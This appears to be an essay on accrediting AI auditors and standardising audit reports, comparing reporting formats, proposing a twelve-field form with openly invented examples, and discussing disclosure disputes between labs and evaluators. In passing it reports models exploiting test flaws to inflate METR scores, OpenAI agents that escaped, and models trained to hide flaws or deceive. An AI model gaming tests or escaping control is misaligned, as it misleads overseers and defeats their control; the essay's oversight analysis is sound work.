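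Rules about auditors themselves also seem ready to adopt. Barring auditors from reviewing controls they designed and requiring them to disclose recent jobs and payments don't depend on the state of AI research, and these rules won't become obsolete with the next model. Opponents of a fixed test method have little reason to object to them.

Researchers could directly test whether accreditation improves AI audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. A cheaper start could be a proficiency test like those used for product laboratories. An accrediting body could give every applicant the same few models with hidden flaws, like those in *AuditBench*, plus some without any, and score applicants on the flaws they found and the false alarms they raised. For moderation,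 applicants could all measure the same classifier, whose error rates the accrediting body already knew. The models and posts would have to be new and secret so that applicants couldn't prepare for them specifically, but each auditor could use whatever methods it liked.

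## What an audit report must state to be comparable

A proficiency test for auditors would work only if every applicant reported its results the same way. Several groups have published formats for reporting AI evaluations, but each leaves out something a reader needs to compare two results. None has a field for a moderation classifier's threshold.

### Four formats, field by field

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card on which auditors describe the circumstances of an audit: who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. For technical details, it refers them to existing guides on each kind of test.

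*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on those technical details. It is a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models. Its 28 criteria were written for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though many would suit other subjects. One of the more demanding criteria is that the report state what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report on a bad test could meet every criterion.

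The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives Canada's advice, as part of a series by members of the international network that wrote the July guidance. It recommends that evaluators report, at a minimum, their purpose, their method, the exact system and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation.

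The fourth format, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), comes from OpenAI, whose systems outsiders evaluate. It recommends that evaluators first state which claim they are testing: what a system can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with another system. It also recommends that they report the budget, because the UK institute found that giving models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance on hacking tasks by up to 59%. Finally, it recommends that they report how they checked for cheating. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test.

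The table shows where the formats differ. A dash means that the format has no specific entry for the field.

| Field | Audit cards | STREAM | Canadian advice | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | When the result goes out of date | – | When the test items date from | – |
| Auditor's access | Yes, with time, computing and funding | Only which safeguards were on | – | Only the tools and safeguards in the test |
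| Grader | – | Method, and any comparison with people | Method, and how far people checked it | Scoring method |
| Classifier's threshold | – | – | – | – |
| Number of tries | – | Number of runs | Whether users get one try or hundreds | Attempts, time and cost |
| Uncertainty | Limitations in general | Yes | Confidence intervals | – |
| Conflicts of interest | Yes | – | Yes | – |

OpenAI's list is the strongest on elicitation but has no entry for the evaluator's ties to the company. The omission may be an oversight, but an evaluator who used only that list could leave out who paid for the work. STREAM has the same gap, though it is meant mainly for developers reporting on their own models, where the conflict of interest is obvious.

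All four formats omit the threshold because they are mainly about language models. An auditor could report it among the "settings" in the Canadian format, but another auditor could follow the same advice and leave it out.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) borrow from business accounting in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their assessors interview everyone from managers to the people a system affects, rate each stage of development against a table of good practice, and make recommendations. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. The report template seems useful for improving one system, but ratings based on interviews are harder to compare than counts of errors.

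All of these formats are meant for people to read. In a machine-readable format, every field has a fixed name and type of value, so software can collect results from many reports and avoid ranking two that used different test items. Researchers have proposed such formats, but most reporting standards still have no machine-readable version, and evaluators who have to fill in several by hand repeat the same work. A shared format would also need shared definitions, because software can't detect that two fields called "false positive rate" describe different kinds of harmless posts.

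### How often published reports contain the fields

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators:

| What the report contains | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 18 |
| The evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Their access or resources | 7 |
| How the company chose them, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
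| What would make the result out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports in the fourth row mostly described the people hired to provide a human score for comparison, not the evaluators. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that Staufer and colleagues read, only eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two for disclosures about access and resources.

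In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three developers' reports from spring 2025. At least one report met 16 of 23 criteria in part or in full, but no single evaluation met nearly that many. The best evaluation in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, and the best in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met five of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question or fully described the elicitation.

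One case shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. After OpenAI reported its results, SecureBio, which designed the test, recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick all the correct answers. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. OpenAI did name the version it used, but few readers would have guessed that the easier version might be hiding an improvement.

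All three researchers helped write STREAM, the rubric they used to grade the companies. To reduce the risk of unfairness, they scored most evaluations twice and let the companies object. Both studies are also old by the standards of AI, and current reports may be better, so the 3 out of 20 figure can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

### One form for both kinds of audit

A form with twelve fields would cover most of what a reader needs. The tables below fill it in for two imaginary products, and **every company, date and number in them is invented**. Seven of the fields work the same way for a moderation API and a chatbot:

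| Field | Moderation API (invented) | Chatbot refusal test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Company A's text API, version 3.2, "hate" score | Company B's chatbot, version 5.1, with its standard filters |
| Date | 2–4 November 2026; out of date after any new version | 9–13 November 2026; out of date after any new version or filter |
| Rule | Auditor's hate-speech rule 1.2: attacks on people for a protected characteristic, except in quotations that condemn them | Auditor's fraud rule 2.0: answers that give usable help with fraud |
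| Source of items | Public posts from two websites: 2,000 harmless and 1,000 hateful | Requests that the auditor wrote: 400 harmful, and 200 harmless ones that look similar |
| Results and uncertainty | Wrong flags: 60 of 2,000, or 3.0% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.8%). Missed hate: 180 of 1,000, or 18.0% (15.7% to 20.5%) | Wrong refusals: 14 of 200, or 7.0% (4.2% to 11.4%). Harmful answers: 110 of 2,000, or 5.5%; after correction for grader errors, 5.1% (2.8% to 7.3%) |
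| Conflicts of interest | Company A paid $80,000 and had no right to edit the report | A foundation paid; one tester worked for Company B until 2025 |
| Exclusions and redactions | Auditor dropped 12 other posts after API errors; no redactions | No exclusions; auditor withheld the harmful requests, and a national institute checked them |

The other five fields need their own version for each kind of product:

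| Field | Moderation API (invented) | Chatbot refusal test (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Access level | Numerical scores, from an ordinary customer's account | Replies only, from an ordinary customer's account, with filters on |
| Grader and its error rates | Three people labelled each post; a second panel disagreed with the label on 12 of 300 posts | For harmful requests, an AI grader that caught 45 of 50 harmful answers and passed 396 of 400 harmless ones, all by this chatbot; for harmless requests, two people |
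| Threshold | 0.50, as Company A recommends; an attached file gives both error rates at other thresholds | 0.60 on the AI grader's score; Company B does not disclose its filters' thresholds |
| Number of tries | One; a repeat of 100 posts gave identical scores | Five for each harmful request, one for each harmless request; the grader flagged at least one answer for 48 of the 400 harmful requests (12%) |
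| Elicitation effort | Default settings, no tuning | Two people spent 20 hours adapting prompts on 50 separate requests; single messages, no tools |

The grader field is the most important. On the moderation form, the second panel disagreed with 4% of the labels, which is more than the 3.0% of harmless posts that the API wrongly flagged. Some of those 60 wrong flags may therefore be labelling mistakes, so a rival's rate of 2.5% would be weak evidence that it wrongly flags fewer harmless posts.

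On the chatbot form, the corrected rate is (0.055 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 5.1%. Its interval allows for uncertainty in the grader's error rates and for five tries at one request not being five independent requests. The correction doesn't apply to the 12%, because false alarms build up over repeated tries. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would, over five independent tries, flag about 5% of the requests that the chatbot handled safely every time. People should read the flagged answers before anyone relies on the 12%.

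In a classifier audit, the threshold belongs to the product, but on the chatbot form the auditor knows only the grader's threshold. The chatbot's filters have thresholds too, and if Company B changes them, the next audit may find a different rate even though the model is the same.

The two forms don't make the API and the chatbot comparable with each other, because the 18.0% is a share of hateful posts and the 5.1% is a share of answers to fraud requests. Forms like these help a reader compare two products of the same kind. The reader should first check that both audits used the same rule, because otherwise their results can't be compared. If only the thresholds differ, the attached file may supply a pair of error rates that match. If the test items differ, some doubt about the comparison remains, which only a shared test set could remove.

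Some companies will still want a test with their preferred tools. A forum proposal, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, suggests reporting results from both the company's set-up and a standard one, as ARC Prize does. This form would then need two versions of the elicitation and results fields, with everything else the same.

An auditor with good records could probably fill in most of the form in an afternoon. Measuring the grader's error rates would take longer because people have to label several hundred answers. An auditor who hasn't checked the grader can't know whether the headline number is right, so this seems a poor step to skip to save time or money. Small auditors may still resent the extra work, and Staufer and colleagues accept that fuller reporting takes time from evaluators who are already short of it.

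### What to withhold, and from whom

The Canadian advice identifies material that evaluators should keep back, even though full publication would make an audit easiest to repeat. A test of whether a chatbot helps with weapons may include correct answers on how to make them. A list of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards, or of misspellings that get slurs past a moderation classifier, shows readers how to do the same. Publishing test items also makes contamination more likely.

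Selective disclosure means giving different readers different amounts of detail. The AAIMES Network advice distinguishes three audiences:

| Audience | What it can receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Results, method, and a description of the test items, possibly with made-up examples |
| Governments and other trusted bodies | Sensitive items and methods, under agreed controls |
| The developer | Detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix |

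The developer needs the successful attacks to repair the product, but if it trains on them, the next audit can't reuse them to measure general safety. The auditor could give the developer the attacks that worked and keep a second set, written in the same way, for the retest.

Withholding only a few test items does little to prevent contamination, because developers can use the published items to generate similar training examples. The Canadian advice therefore concludes that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. Evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Reed and colleagues argue that readers can learn a lot about a test's difficulty from a single published example, and that publishing only one keeps many of the benefits of a private test.

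Someone other than the evaluator still needs to check the private items. Under STREAM, a developer that withholds a sensitive detail can show it to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues had public safety in mind, but a similar statement could work for items withheld to prevent contamination. The statement should say what the third party did, because reading 50 of 400 items for obvious errors is useful but much less thorough than running the test again.

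An auditor could also publish a digital fingerprint of the test file before the audit starts. This short code reveals nothing useful about the items but changes if anyone alters a single character. If the auditor later opens the file to a regulator, the regulator can confirm that nobody removed the items on which the company did badly, though not that the items were good to begin with.

### The dispute over publication

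Both sides want to keep hazardous items from the public, so these cause little argument. Trade secrets are harder because the company usually decides what counts as one. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

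*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' differing answers. Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. The two sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and one added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

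Companies have a legitimate concern that evaluators who work inside a laboratory may see how it trains its models and could later take that knowledge to a rival. Secrets also cannot be taken back once they are published. A new evaluator may misunderstand the system, and a company that reads the draft can correct factual mistakes before the report is published.

The case against company control is that a company could withhold information needed to judge a model's risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such information can overlap with what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property. For example, if an unusual training method makes a model more likely to deceive people, a reader can't assess the danger without learning something about the method.

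A right to approve the whole report is worse than a right to remove details, because it can distort the published record even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose that five auditors each test the same chatbot with 500 harmful requests, and that its true rate of harmful answers is 2%. Their results will vary by chance, and the lowest of the five will be about 1.3% on average. If the company approved only the most favourable report, the chatbot's published rate of harmful answers would be about a third lower than its true rate. Approving only new firms' reports limits this problem but doesn't remove it, since new firms also hope to be invited back.

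Before anyone knows the results of an audit, the auditor should commit to publishing them. In the forum proposal, the auditor agrees in advance to release the results when the company launches the model. A public list of audits under way would also help, because readers could ask what happened to any that never appeared.

Edits to an audit report can matter even when they remove no facts. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* reports that the investigators of OpenAI's escaped agents changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after the company commented on it. The investigators said that, apart from the omissions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. The comments may well have improved the report, but a reader can't judge a change of emphasis without seeing the earlier draft. An auditor could therefore publish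 the company's comments alongside the final version, with secret details removed.

Two other protections under discussion could make results harder to compare. One is to stop evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time, which would reduce the risk of leaks but could rule out designs like that of METR's Frontier Risk Report. The other is to have company employees watch the evaluators work. The observers might see unpublished test items and learn which problems the evaluators suspect, which is the evaluators' side of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

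For products that the public can already use, the twelve-field form could limit the dispute over trade secrets to the rest of the report. The form lists error counts, dates, the number of tries and the auditor's ties to the company, and very little of that would help a rival build a better model. Before testing, a company could agree that it may correct factual errors in the form but may redact it only to protect hazardous items.

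This would work less well for models that a company uses only internally, because even the score may be commercially sensitive. For these audits, the redactions field should record how many passages the company removed, which fields they affect, why the company said it removed them, and, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, whether the auditor's conclusion depends on them. If the company removed the evidence for the main finding, readers will at least know not to compare that finding with one that anyone can check.
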